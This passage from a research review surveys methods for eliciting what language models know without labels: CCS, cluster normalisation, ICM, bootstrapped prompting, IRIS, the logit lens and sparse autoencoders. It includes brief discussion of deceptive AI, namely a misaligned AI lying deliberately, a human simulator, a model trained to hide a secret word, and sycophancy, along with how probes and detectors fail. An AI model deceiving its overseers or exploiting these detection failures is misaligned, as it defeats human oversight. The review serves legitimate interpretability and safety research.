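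The discussion under Sam Marks's 2024 post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, contains two kinds of explanation for why a model would represent a combination as useless as "positive" with "Banana". The model may compute many combinations early on because later layers could use some of them. Or the combinations may be accidental. If the model computes "positive" slightly differently when "Banana" is present, a probe can pick up the difference.

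Under either explanation, combinations like these should be less salient than the features they combine. In one participant's early attempt to check this, probes read each of two features with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%, which a probe could also reach by detecting a simpler combination. If models compute truth because it is useful, it should usually be more salient than the accidental combinations, and a distracting feature would have to be strong for the search to return it instead.

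Results on other data are consistent with this explanation. When the task was to choose a text's topic, the right choice remained the largest signal in Chinchilla despite the added words, and PCA and k-means still found it. CCS sometimes found the right choice and sometimes the difference between "Banana" and "Shed". The added words also had less effect on the results with T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, although some CCS runs still picked out those words instead.

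### Alice's opinion

The next experiment replaced "Banana" with somebody's opinion, which real data is more likely to contain. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and included her opinion of whether the review was positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues chose her opinion at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the review's actual sentiment. Mentioning her opinion once was enough to produce this result with Chinchilla and the older model T5-11B. With T5-FLAN-XXL, the researchers had to repeat it several times to get a similarly clear result.

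Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether the same word appeared twice, which is a simpler explanation than that they detected Alice's beliefs. If Alice says "positive" and the label is also "positive", the words match, and if the label is "negative", they don't. The experiment's results fit both explanations.

A third experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to choose which of two topics a text was about. The prompt began with worked examples in which Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company. For companies, she deliberately answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues set each probe's sign using only the other half, so a probe that predicted Alice's answers would be right on that half and wrong on the texts about companies.

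Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla followed Alice, and they differed from the rest only in their random starting points. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers, and T5-FLAN-XXL showed no effect with any method.

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce this result on a smaller model, Mistral-7B, where none of their CCS probes followed Alice. But the model's own accuracy on texts about companies fell from 96% with ordinary examples to 39% with the anti-capitalist ones, while PCA on its hidden states scored 100% in both cases. The search without labels therefore recovered correct answers that the model no longer gave, which is what Burns and colleagues had hoped for. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Mistral-7B is too small to represent Alice's bias as clearly as Chinchilla does. If that is right, this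 kind of distraction could get worse as models improve.

### The wording of the prompt

In the last of these experiments, Farquhar and colleagues added no distraction and varied only the instructions. They asked Chinchilla whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were true or false. The default prompt had no instructions, a second told the model to take each question literally and beware of common myths, and a third presented those same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith. All three label-free methods did poorly with the default prompt and better with either of the others, although the other models did not show this pattern clearly.

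Laurito and colleagues found TruthfulQA too ambiguous to support a conclusion, so they repeated the test on Mistral-7B with CommonClaim, another collection of true and false statements.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| PCA on pair differences | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The probe trained with labels (bottom row) did equally well under all three wordings, which suggests that the truth signal was there each time and that the instructions mainly changed its size relative to other signals. Someone with no labels would have had no principled way to choose between the wordings, even though the choice changed PCA's score by 13 points.

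### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito and colleagues also proposed a remedy for the distractions, called cluster normalisation. It changes the centring step and leaves the rest of the search alone:

1. Average the two hidden states of each pair to get m = ½(h⁺ + h⁻). Whatever differs between the two halves tends to cancel, and whatever they share remains, including an added word such as "Banana".
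2. Sort these averages into clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups and doesn't need to know in advance how many there are.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the average "positive" state from every "positive" state and the average "negative" state from every "negative" one. Then divide by the spread within the cluster.
4. Fit CCS or PCA to the results.

In the table of combinations above, every "positive" state in the "Banana" cluster is at +1, so the cluster's average is also +1 and subtracting it moves them all to 0. The same happens in the other three clusters, which removes the distraction. The difference between true and false remains because each cluster contains both good and bad reviews.

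| Test on Mistral-7B | Method | Ordinary centring | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% |

Probes trained with labels scored 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion, so a gap remained. Cluster normalisation did not change the effect of the prompt's wording, where there was no added feature to remove. It also cannot distinguish a model's own judgement from one the model attributes to a character, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge.

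The method assumes that the average of a pair holds no information about the right answer. This could fail for film reviews, because both halves of a pair contain the same review, so their average may well encode whether the review is favourable. If the clusters separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, "positive" would be true throughout one cluster and false throughout the other, and step 3 would remove truth along with everything else. This evidently didn't happen on Mistral-7B, but it would be hard to notice without labels if it did.

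### Distractions in more realistic data

Words like "Banana" are an artificial test. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder and mostly more realistic tests. They argue that the usual test sets overstate how well label-free methods work, because truth is the most salient feature in them, about half the answers are true, and every question has an answer. They made datasets that lacked each of these advantages and tried a range of methods on them, using the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1, which had not been trained as assistants.

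| Method | How it scores a statement | Labels used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Logit margin between the two answers | None |
| Bootstrapped prompting | The same, after examples that the model labelled itself | None |
| CCS and PCA | Probes fitted to contrast pairs | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Probe trained on which of two numbers is larger | Easy questions only |
| CCS with easy labels | Probe trained on the CCS loss and the easy questions together | Easy questions only |
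| Ensemble weighted by consensus | Many random probes or principal components, signed to agree with one another | None |
| Ensemble weighted by easy questions | The same, favouring those that do well on the easy questions | Easy questions only |

For comparison, they trained probes on the correct labels for the task itself. They chose the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary maths problems, and used whichever sign scored better for the label-free probes. Both choices favour the label-free methods.

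The first dataset came from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Each prompt showed the 8-billion-parameter model a right and a wrong solution and asked which was more correct. Canavan and colleagues made one solution, chosen at random, stand out. In the sycophancy version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given that solution's answer. In the other versions, the chosen solution had extra punctuation or used a different tense.

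The professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within 2 points with the change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is plausible, but they inferred salience from the drop in accuracy and didn't measure it separately, for instance by checking how much the hidden states varied with each feature. A professor's opinion is also usually good evidence about a maths problem, and nothing in the prompt revealed that this one was random.

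Cluster normalisation had worked against "Banana" and "Shed", but it did not appreciably improve results here. This may be because the professor gives a different number for each problem, so the pairs may not cluster neatly by which solution the professor favours.

The other two datasets already contained competing features. LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's scores matched political leaning better than correctness, as they should. With a prompt about whether the statement was correct, the scores from every method except ensembles of principal components still matched political leaning better.

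The result was similar on Civil Comments, a set of reader comments from news sites. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced scores that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

These failures occurred even though the prompts explicitly named the desired property. The easy-to-hard probe also failed, although its training labels were about truth, so a few labels from another task don't guarantee that a probe will ignore a salient distraction. Part of the result on LIAR may have arisen because the 8-billion-parameter model didn't know whether many of the politicians' claims were correct, which would have left little truth signal for any method to find.

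### Training sets with mostly one answer

Subtracting group averages can remove the truth signal when nearly all the right answers are the same, as the section on CCS explained. Canavan and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by varying the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. When every solution was correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. When every solution was wrong, they did at least as well as with a balanced set. Subtracting the averages should remove the truth signal equally in both cases, and the researchers had no explanation for the difference.

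They also tested the methods on a more realistic task, distinguishing malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. Someone building such a detector would have mostly safe examples, so the training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model had an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87. This probe isn't trained on the unbalanced data, so the imbalance can't harm it, but its AUROC on the smaller model was only 0.67.

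Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues explain in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same work, that the label-free methods did poorly even on the balanced version because of other salient features such as length. The dataset also has a flaw that could make detection look easier than it is. A weaker model wrote at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could gain some accuracy by recognising the weaker model's commands.

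### Questions without an answer

A useful method should give middling scores to questions that the model can't answer. To test this on the 70-billion-parameter model, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, such as claims about what gun laws should be. Ideally, correct solutions would score very high, wrong solutions very low, and opinions in between.

They measured this with a quantity called relative confidence. Let G be the scores on the maths problems and P the scores on the political claims, with averages μ_G and μ_P. If we draw from the two sets equally often, the variance of the mixture is

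Var(X) = ½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)².

Relative confidence is the share of this variance that comes from within the maths scores:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / Var(X).

Some invented numbers show how it behaves.

| Behaviour | Var(G) | Var(P) | μ_G − μ_P | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive on maths, neutral on politics | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Equally decisive on both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
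| Mostly separates maths from politics | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | about 5% |

Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some whose AUROC on the maths problems was above 0.8. Some methods therefore produced good rankings on answerable questions without assigning appropriate uncertainty to unanswerable ones.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS learned to separate maths from politics, another case of a search returning the most salient feature. Bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. A probe trained with labels, including a target of 0.5 for the political claims, did much better, which shows that the hidden states contained enough information for the task. Canavan and colleagues concede that nobody would naturally mix school maths with political opinions, and the sharp contrast between the two made it easy for a method to sort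 the claims by topic. In real data, the questions that a model can't answer may look much more like the ones it can answer.

### What ensembles and easy labels added

The ensembles and easy labels were attempts to get around these problems. If the most salient feature is the wrong one, a less salient direction may still be right, so collecting many directions and combining them could help. Researchers could then use easy labelled questions to find which directions are related to truth.

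Both ideas helped in some cases. On LIAR, ensembles of principal components were the only methods to track factual correctness better than political leaning, but they didn't repeat this success on Civil Comments. The easy-to-hard probe detected malicious commands well, but only on the larger model. In the test with unanswerable questions, an ensemble weighted by its results on easy questions ranked the maths solutions less well than the best methods. Rescaling an ensemble's members to have equal influence worsened the results under sycophancy. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges.

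Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice. People would use these methods mainly where they have no correct labels. Without those labels, a probe that tracks political leaning or text length may look just like one that tracks truth.

### Can consistency single out what a model knows?

In published estimates, five of the six researchers who ran the Alice experiments gave a probability of more than 95% that CCS is unlikely to help directly in making AI systems safe, and about 70% that the same is true of label-free consistency methods in general. They expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many different people and characters. Those beliefs are mostly consistent too, so more consistency checks would not rule them out.

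Burns foresaw this objection in 2022 and thought it could be met. A model may be able to represent what any particular person would say, but doing so all the time would be of little use. Burns therefore expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently, such as whether a statement is true and whether a human would think so. A modified version of CCS could find one of these features, then search for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until it had found them all. Ten yes-or-no facts would then be enough to pick out the right one, even from 1,024 candidates.

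Burns also suggested how to get those facts without labels. On questions that are too hard for people, the feature for "what a human would say" should be near 50%, because the human doesn't know. If the model has the answer, the feature for its own belief should be close to 0% or 100%, so we would choose the candidate that stays confident on these questions.

The first part of this argument depends on how many truth-like features there are, and nobody in this debate has counted them. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many, since predicting text from the internet requires a model to keep track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. That shows such features would be useful, but not that they are present whatever the prompt, which is what matters for Burns's argument. The researchers tried to find them by assembling statements that implied a political stance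 and its typical mistakes, hoping that CCS would discover the beliefs of someone who held that stance, but got only inconsistent and inaccurate probes. They still think the idea is probably right, and say the attempt may have failed for reasons that include a possible bug and the limits of Chinchilla.

However, the effect of the prompt's wording is some evidence against Burns's view. If a model consistently represented its own belief as one of a few prominent features, a reminder to avoid myths should have mattered less than it did.

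The test with hard questions also works only on questions where people would admit to not knowing, because people are often confident and wrong. Nor does it exclude characters who would claim to know, such as a fictional superintelligent machine. Burns considered a version of this case, in which a model also represents what a misaligned AI would say, and sketched a way to recognise it. To lie deliberately, the misaligned AI must keep track of when it is lying, and this should leave traces in the model's representations.

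A more immediate problem is that the test only works if the probe's confidence is meaningful. The CCS loss rewards confidence on every question, whether or not the model knows the answer, and Canavan and colleagues found that existing methods were often as confident about political opinions as about maths. Hard factual questions may differ from matters of opinion, but the result means that confidence from current probes is a poor guide to which candidate is the model's own belief.

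Burns acknowledged that the models of 2022 may have represented only something like "what a human would say", in which case there was no separate belief for the early experiments to find. A fair test would need questions that people can't answer but can check later, and a model that represents the answers.

A similar ambiguity affects training, as Christiano and colleagues showed with their human simulator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on a system's answers can produce such a simulator even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. This can happen whenever the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the training method has no preference among equally capable systems. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, a fully capable system is certain to become a simulator.

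The proof applies to feedback that depends only on behaviour, so methods that examine hidden states could in principle escape it, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback. But these methods don't remove the ambiguity if consistency is the only criterion, since a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. The five researchers who published their credences said they would become more optimistic if someone showed that models encode their own knowledge differently from the knowledge of the characters they simulate.

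## Using the model's own consistent answers as labels

CCS looks for consistency in a model's hidden states. Other methods look for it in the model's outputs. The model labels a set of questions itself, and a procedure revises the labels until they are consistent with one another. Researchers then use these labels in place of human ones.

Most of these methods rely on few-shot prompting, which puts labelled examples in the prompt before the question. A base model, trained only to predict text, tends to continue the pattern. If the examples are labelled according to whether they are true, the model will probably label the next claim according to whether it is true.

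### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which gives a score to a whole set of labels. Let D be a set of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The main part of the score is mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples).

Here p is the probability the model gives to label yᵢ when the prompt contains all the other examples with their labels. P(D) is never above zero, and it gets closer to zero as the labels become easier to predict from one another.

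Labels can be easy to predict for a trivial reason, such as all being "True". ICM therefore also counts the contradictions in the set, I(D), using simple rules. Two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right, and if A is better than B, then B can't be better than A. The full objective is

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D),

where α is a weight that Wen and colleagues first set to 50.

They illustrate the score with four statements:

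1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The table shows scores for four ways of labelling them, based on invented probabilities. For simplicity, every label in a row has the same probability given the other three.

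| Labels for 1–4 | Probability of each label | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −139 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The labels in the top row follow the ordinary meaning of "harmless", so any three of them make the fourth easy to guess. In the third row, the labels for lying and honesty follow that meaning but the labels for the code reverse it, so neither pair is a clear guide to the other. The labels in the second row follow a single rule, roughly "more harmful", but it clashes with the wording of the statements. This clash lets ICM tell "true" from "false" without the extra bit of information that CCS needs, provided the model understands the wording.

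With these numbers, though, labelling everything "True" gets the best score. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, but even a penalty of 4 is small compared with a term multiplied by 50. Wen and colleagues also found in practice that maximising the score left many contradictions, so their search repairs contradictions directly as well.

### Searching for the labels

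There are 2ⁿ ways to put yes-or-no labels on n examples, far too many to try. ICM instead builds up a good set step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example, favouring those that share a rule with an example already in the set. The search can also return to a labelled example and correct it.
3. Give it whichever label the model finds more probable given the rest of the set.
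4. If two labels now contradict each other, compare the consistent ways to label that pair and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Work out the change in the score, Δ. If the score rose, keep the new labels. If it fell, keep them with probability e^(Δ/T).

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls during the search. The search would accept a drop of 5 points 61% of the time at the start, but only about 2% of the time after 1,000 steps. Accepting some early losses helps the search escape a poor set of labels.

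The researchers then either put the final labels in a prompt or fine-tune the model (train it further) on them. They don't read the model's hidden states at any step.

### How accurate the labels are

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on base versions of Llama 3.1, using TruthfulQA, the maths problems of GSM8K, Alpaca and a set of blog posts. The Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies, and the blog task is to say which of two posts a man wrote.

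| Source of labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.1% | 92.0% | – | 80.5% |
| Crowd workers | – | – | 65.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% | 77.0% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% | 79.7% |
| None (CCS probe) | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% | – |

ICM performed within about a percentage point of correct labels wherever these were available. The blog posts are the most relevant test for questions beyond human ability, since human annotators labelled only 60% of them correctly.

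The gap between ICM and CCS is harder to interpret because ICM fine-tunes the model or shows it many examples, whereas CCS fits a linear probe to fixed hidden states. The gap therefore doesn't show that outputs contain more information than hidden states.

The TruthfulQA result also has a flaw, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. The consistency rule for that dataset used the correct labels, because it forced any two wrong answers to the same question to have the same label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host the national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. If the model recognised London as wrong, the rule would make it label Rome and Moscow wrong too, even if it didn't recognise them as wrong. This flaw probably explains only part of the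 result, because accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the rule. On Alpaca, the search almost always gave every example the same label when there was no consistency rule.

### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They then trained a reward model, which scores replies, on these labels and used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce replies with high scores.

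Thousands of long replies don't fit into one prompt, so the researchers measured predictability by fine-tuning instead. They split the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all parts but one, and used it to relabel the part left out. They did this for every part and repeated the whole process several times.

For comparison, they trained a second assistant in the same way, but with the kind of human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. A reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. The researchers suspect that human labels are especially good for maths and code, where answers are clearly right or wrong.

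ICM did less well when the two reward models were tested directly. The one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average, and on two difficult test sets it reached 66% while most of the others were near chance. But a reward model trained on only 512 human labels did worse than one trained using ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs. ICM could therefore be useful where human labels are scarce, though the scores for the finished assistants came from another model rather than from users.

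*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) extends the method to moral questions. A reward model that started from 4,000 ICM labels judged them with 71.3–75.4% accuracy, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels.

### Bootstrapped few-shot prompting

Shrivastava and colleagues tested how much each component of ICM contributes. Their simplest test put examples with random labels in the prompt. On Alpaca, a prompt with one such example scored within a percentage point of prompts with correct labels. Even wrong labels show the type of question and the form of the answer, so part of the improvement that looks like recovered knowledge comes from making the task clearer. On GSM8K, random labels helped less, reaching about 61% where correct labels reached 68%.

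Bootstrapped few-shot prompting closes much of this remaining gap. The model first labels some examples with no help. Eight of these, half labelled "True" and half "False", go into a prompt that the model uses to label a new batch. Then 128 examples from that batch go into the final prompt. If each round's labels are somewhat better than the last, the final prompt is much better than the first. This procedure tends to increase mutual predictability without calculating it, because each new label depends on earlier ones.

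The table shows how much of the distance between unaided answers and results with correct labels each method covered across GSM8K, Alpaca and TruthfulQA.

| Method | Few-shot prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the prompt | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Bootstrapping also needs much less computation than ICM. Each step of ICM recalculates the probability of every label in the set, so the total work grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 1,000 examples with ICM takes at least about 500,000 runs of the model, whereas bootstrapping needs a few runs per example. On four high-end chips, ICM took hours to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

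Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's published accuracy, even with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then collapsed to about 46% before the search finished. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the collapse, but finding the peak requires correct labels. They also noticed that the original prompts ended with a stray space, which makes Llama models more likely to continue with a number than a word. This probably lowered the unaided scores and made ICM's improvement look larger. In their own tests on the blog posts, unaided answers were about 75% accurate, compared with the 65% Wen and colleagues reported.

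All these results come from training sets of roughly 2,000 examples. With about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by around 10 percentage points, while the label-free methods mostly didn't improve and sometimes collapsed to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the model learns new things from a large set of correct labels, which it can't do from its own labels. They did not test ICM at this size.

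### Why consistent labels can be right

If nobody supplies labels, the accuracy must come from somewhere else. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that it comes from the model's original training. They define the coherence of a set of labels as

C(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, the labelled examples before it).

If the model's predictions follow the rules of probability, C(D) is the log probability of the entire set. A model that has learned a lot about the world should give a high probability to a set of correct answers. Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee along these lines when some correct labels are available, but offer only a conjecture for when there are none.

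ICM's score differs slightly because it conditions each label on all the others, not just the earlier ones. This can give an unlikely set of labels a high score. Suppose a model gives two claims an 88% chance of both being false, a 10% chance of both being true, and a 1% chance for each mixed case. If one claim is false, the other is false with probability 0.88/0.89, or 99%. If one is true, the other is true with probability 0.10/0.11, or 91%. The mutual predictability of "both true" is therefore almost as high as that of "both false", although "both false" is nearly nine times as likely.

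Pushing coherence too far can also reduce accuracy. Qiu and colleagues ran 40 rounds of relabelling on GSM8K with a small Llama model. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, but the best round of each run averaged 45.9%. Some of that difference is luck, since picking the best of 40 noisy results inflates the score. But runs also collapsed onto narrow sets of answers that were coherent but wrong, which the researchers limited by continually mixing in predictions from the starting examples.

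### Training a hidden-state detector on the model's outputs

Labels from a model's outputs can also train a detector that reads its hidden states. In *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) do this with IRIS, a method for detecting false statements. They prompt a model to check a statement step by step and store the hidden state at the last token of its response. They also ask the model for the probability that the statement is correct. A small neural network then learns to predict this stated probability from the hidden state.

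Because some of the stated probabilities are wrong, the network doesn't have to match them exactly. Its target is

t = βỹ + (1 − β)ŷ,

where ỹ is the stated probability and ŷ is the network's current prediction. If β is 0.8, the model states 0.2 and the network predicts 0.9, the target is 0.34. The network can therefore resist a label that doesn't fit the pattern in the rest of the data.

Srey and colleagues tested IRIS with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on True-False, a set of simple factual statements, and on HaluEval2 and HELM, two sets of text generated by language models.

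| Method | Labels for training | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason and answer | None | 87.5% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| CCS | None | 63.2% | 56.9% | 56.8% |
| IRIS | Model's stated confidence | 90.4% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| Detector reading the statement | Correct answers | 89.7% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| Detector reading the model's check | Correct answers | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% |

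The detectors in the last two rows differ only in which hidden states they read, and reading those from the model's check of the statement worked better on all three datasets. IRIS nearly matched the better detector on simple facts but scored 9 points lower on HELM, where better labels would evidently have helped.

The detector can correct some of the model's wrong answers. Given the statement that giant anteaters walk, the model described how they walk in its reasoning but then concluded "FALSE", while the detector classified the statement as true. The detector's advantage over the model's stated confidence was greatest in small models, at 12% for one with half a billion parameters.

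However, the detector depends on the outputs that supply its labels. When Srey and colleagues added "I think the answer is false" to the prompts for checking statements, accuracy fell only from 90.4% to 88.9%. When they added similar hints to the prompts that asked for a probability, the model's answers all dropped towards zero, so the detector had nothing to learn from. Poorly worded prompts had a similar effect on maths problems.

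*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) combines outputs and hidden states, in a way closer to ICM, to find the first wrong step in a solution to a maths problem. The researchers place several solutions in one prompt, mark each step "+" or "−", and use the model's probabilities for these marks to score the whole set. They then train a detector, which reads the hidden state after each step, to choose marks that score highly. On four sets of problems, the detector did 8.5 to 13.3 points better than the same model judging each solution separately, on a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. Here too, the score used for training could be misleadingly high when every solution had the same label, and the researchers had to add a correction.

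The methods therefore use outputs and hidden states at different points:

| Method | Where the labels come from | What gives the final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | Output probabilities, given the other labels | The model's output |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | Output probabilities, given earlier labels | The model's output |
| IRIS | Confidence stated in the output | A detector on hidden states |
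| Gadetsky and colleagues | Output probabilities for a set of solutions | A detector on hidden states |
| CCS | No labels, only a consistency rule | A probe on hidden states |

### Concepts the model lacks and concepts that mislead it

All the methods that generate labels need a concept that the model already applies coherently. To show what happens without one, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. They gave ICM pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned the sun, and asked which was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the task connected "better" with the sun. A person could have conveyed the preference with a few labels or a one-sentence instruction. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, Wen and colleagues accept that people still need to describe the task.

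Labels can also predict one another well and still track the wrong concept. Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to the objection that too many properties satisfy the CCS loss. Requiring it excludes many of those properties, since a model is unlikely to learn from a few examples that the labels depend on whether a question has an even number of letters. But it doesn't exclude a political outlook or a set of popular misconceptions, whose parts predict one another well. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their techniques to recover superhuman knowledge where people hold beliefs that are consistent, prominent and false. In stress tests by Canavan and colleagues, bootstrapped prompting followed political leaning instead of correctness.

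Coherence may still help to expose falsehoods that a model can't recognise one at a time. Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write honest solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, and deceptive solutions that were wrong but convincing. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it read each solution alone. The solutions in a group became more probable when the model read them together, and this increase was larger for the honest solutions, perhaps because correct solutions to related problems rely on the same mathematics. But the researchers didn't ask GPT-5 to make its errors agree with one another, so the test doesn't show whether coherence would expose falsehoods designed to fit together.

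## Describing hidden states when the concept is not known in advance

The methods described so far all start from a question, such as whether a statement is true. Someone investigating why a model behaves strangely may not know what to ask. Other methods describe a hidden state and leave the researcher to notice what matters. The description can be made up of the model's own tokens, directions learned from data, or ordinary sentences.

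### The logit lens

A model already has a way to turn its last hidden state into words, namely the matrix that gives each token a logit. The logit lens, which a writer called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

logits_ℓ = W·norm(h_ℓ),

where W is the matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model normally does just before it. The result is often meaningful because each layer adds to the hidden state without overwriting it. The tokens with the highest logits serve as the description.

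Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tried this on a model they had trained to hint at the word "gold" without ever writing it. After the model hinted at something that is both a metal and a colour, the top 100 tokens at a middle layer included "gold", "metal", "medal" and words for gold in several other languages. "Sorry" and "apologies" also ranked high, so someone still had to decide which tokens mattered.

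The logit lens does not account for what the remaining layers would do to the hidden state. The Jacobian lens, from 2026, roughly corrects for this, as *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) explains. It measures how small changes at layer ℓ change the final hidden state, averages this effect over many prompts and positions to get a matrix J, and uses W·J in place of W. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls it an imperfect approximation that could still become a standard tool for auditors. Both lenses can describe a hidden state only with single tokens, which makes them awkward to use for ideas that take a sentence to express.

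### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool that Tiwari and colleagues used to take a truth probe apart, learns its own vocabulary of directions. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate code. For a hidden state h, the code z and the reconstruction ĥ are

z = f(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec,

where f typically turns negative numbers into zeros. Each d is a learned direction, and the matching z measures how strongly that direction is present. A direction together with its strength is called a feature. Training minimises

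‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. Researchers hope that each hidden state is built from a few meaningful directions, out of a set much larger than the number of entries in the vector. If so, an SAE trained to use few features at a time should find those directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the small model Gemma-2-2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 entries. They aimed for 80 to 320 active features at a time.

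Training without labels leaves the features unnamed. To name one, a person or another model looks at the texts where the feature is most active and describes what they have in common. The description passes the usual test if it predicts where the feature will be active in new text. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can pass by capturing something that merely accompanies the feature, and then fail on different data. Some features correspond to personas, the subject of the next section.

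People also decide which features to look at. Cywiński and colleagues ranked them by

score = (average strength in this text) × log(1 / share of all text where the feature is active).

A feature active on one token in a thousand gets about ten times the weight of one active on half of all tokens. This weighting favours distinctive features, but it also relies on the assumption that the researcher is looking for something rare.

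A good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the directions the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial vectors, each a sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE could therefore lack a separate feature for a rare concept.

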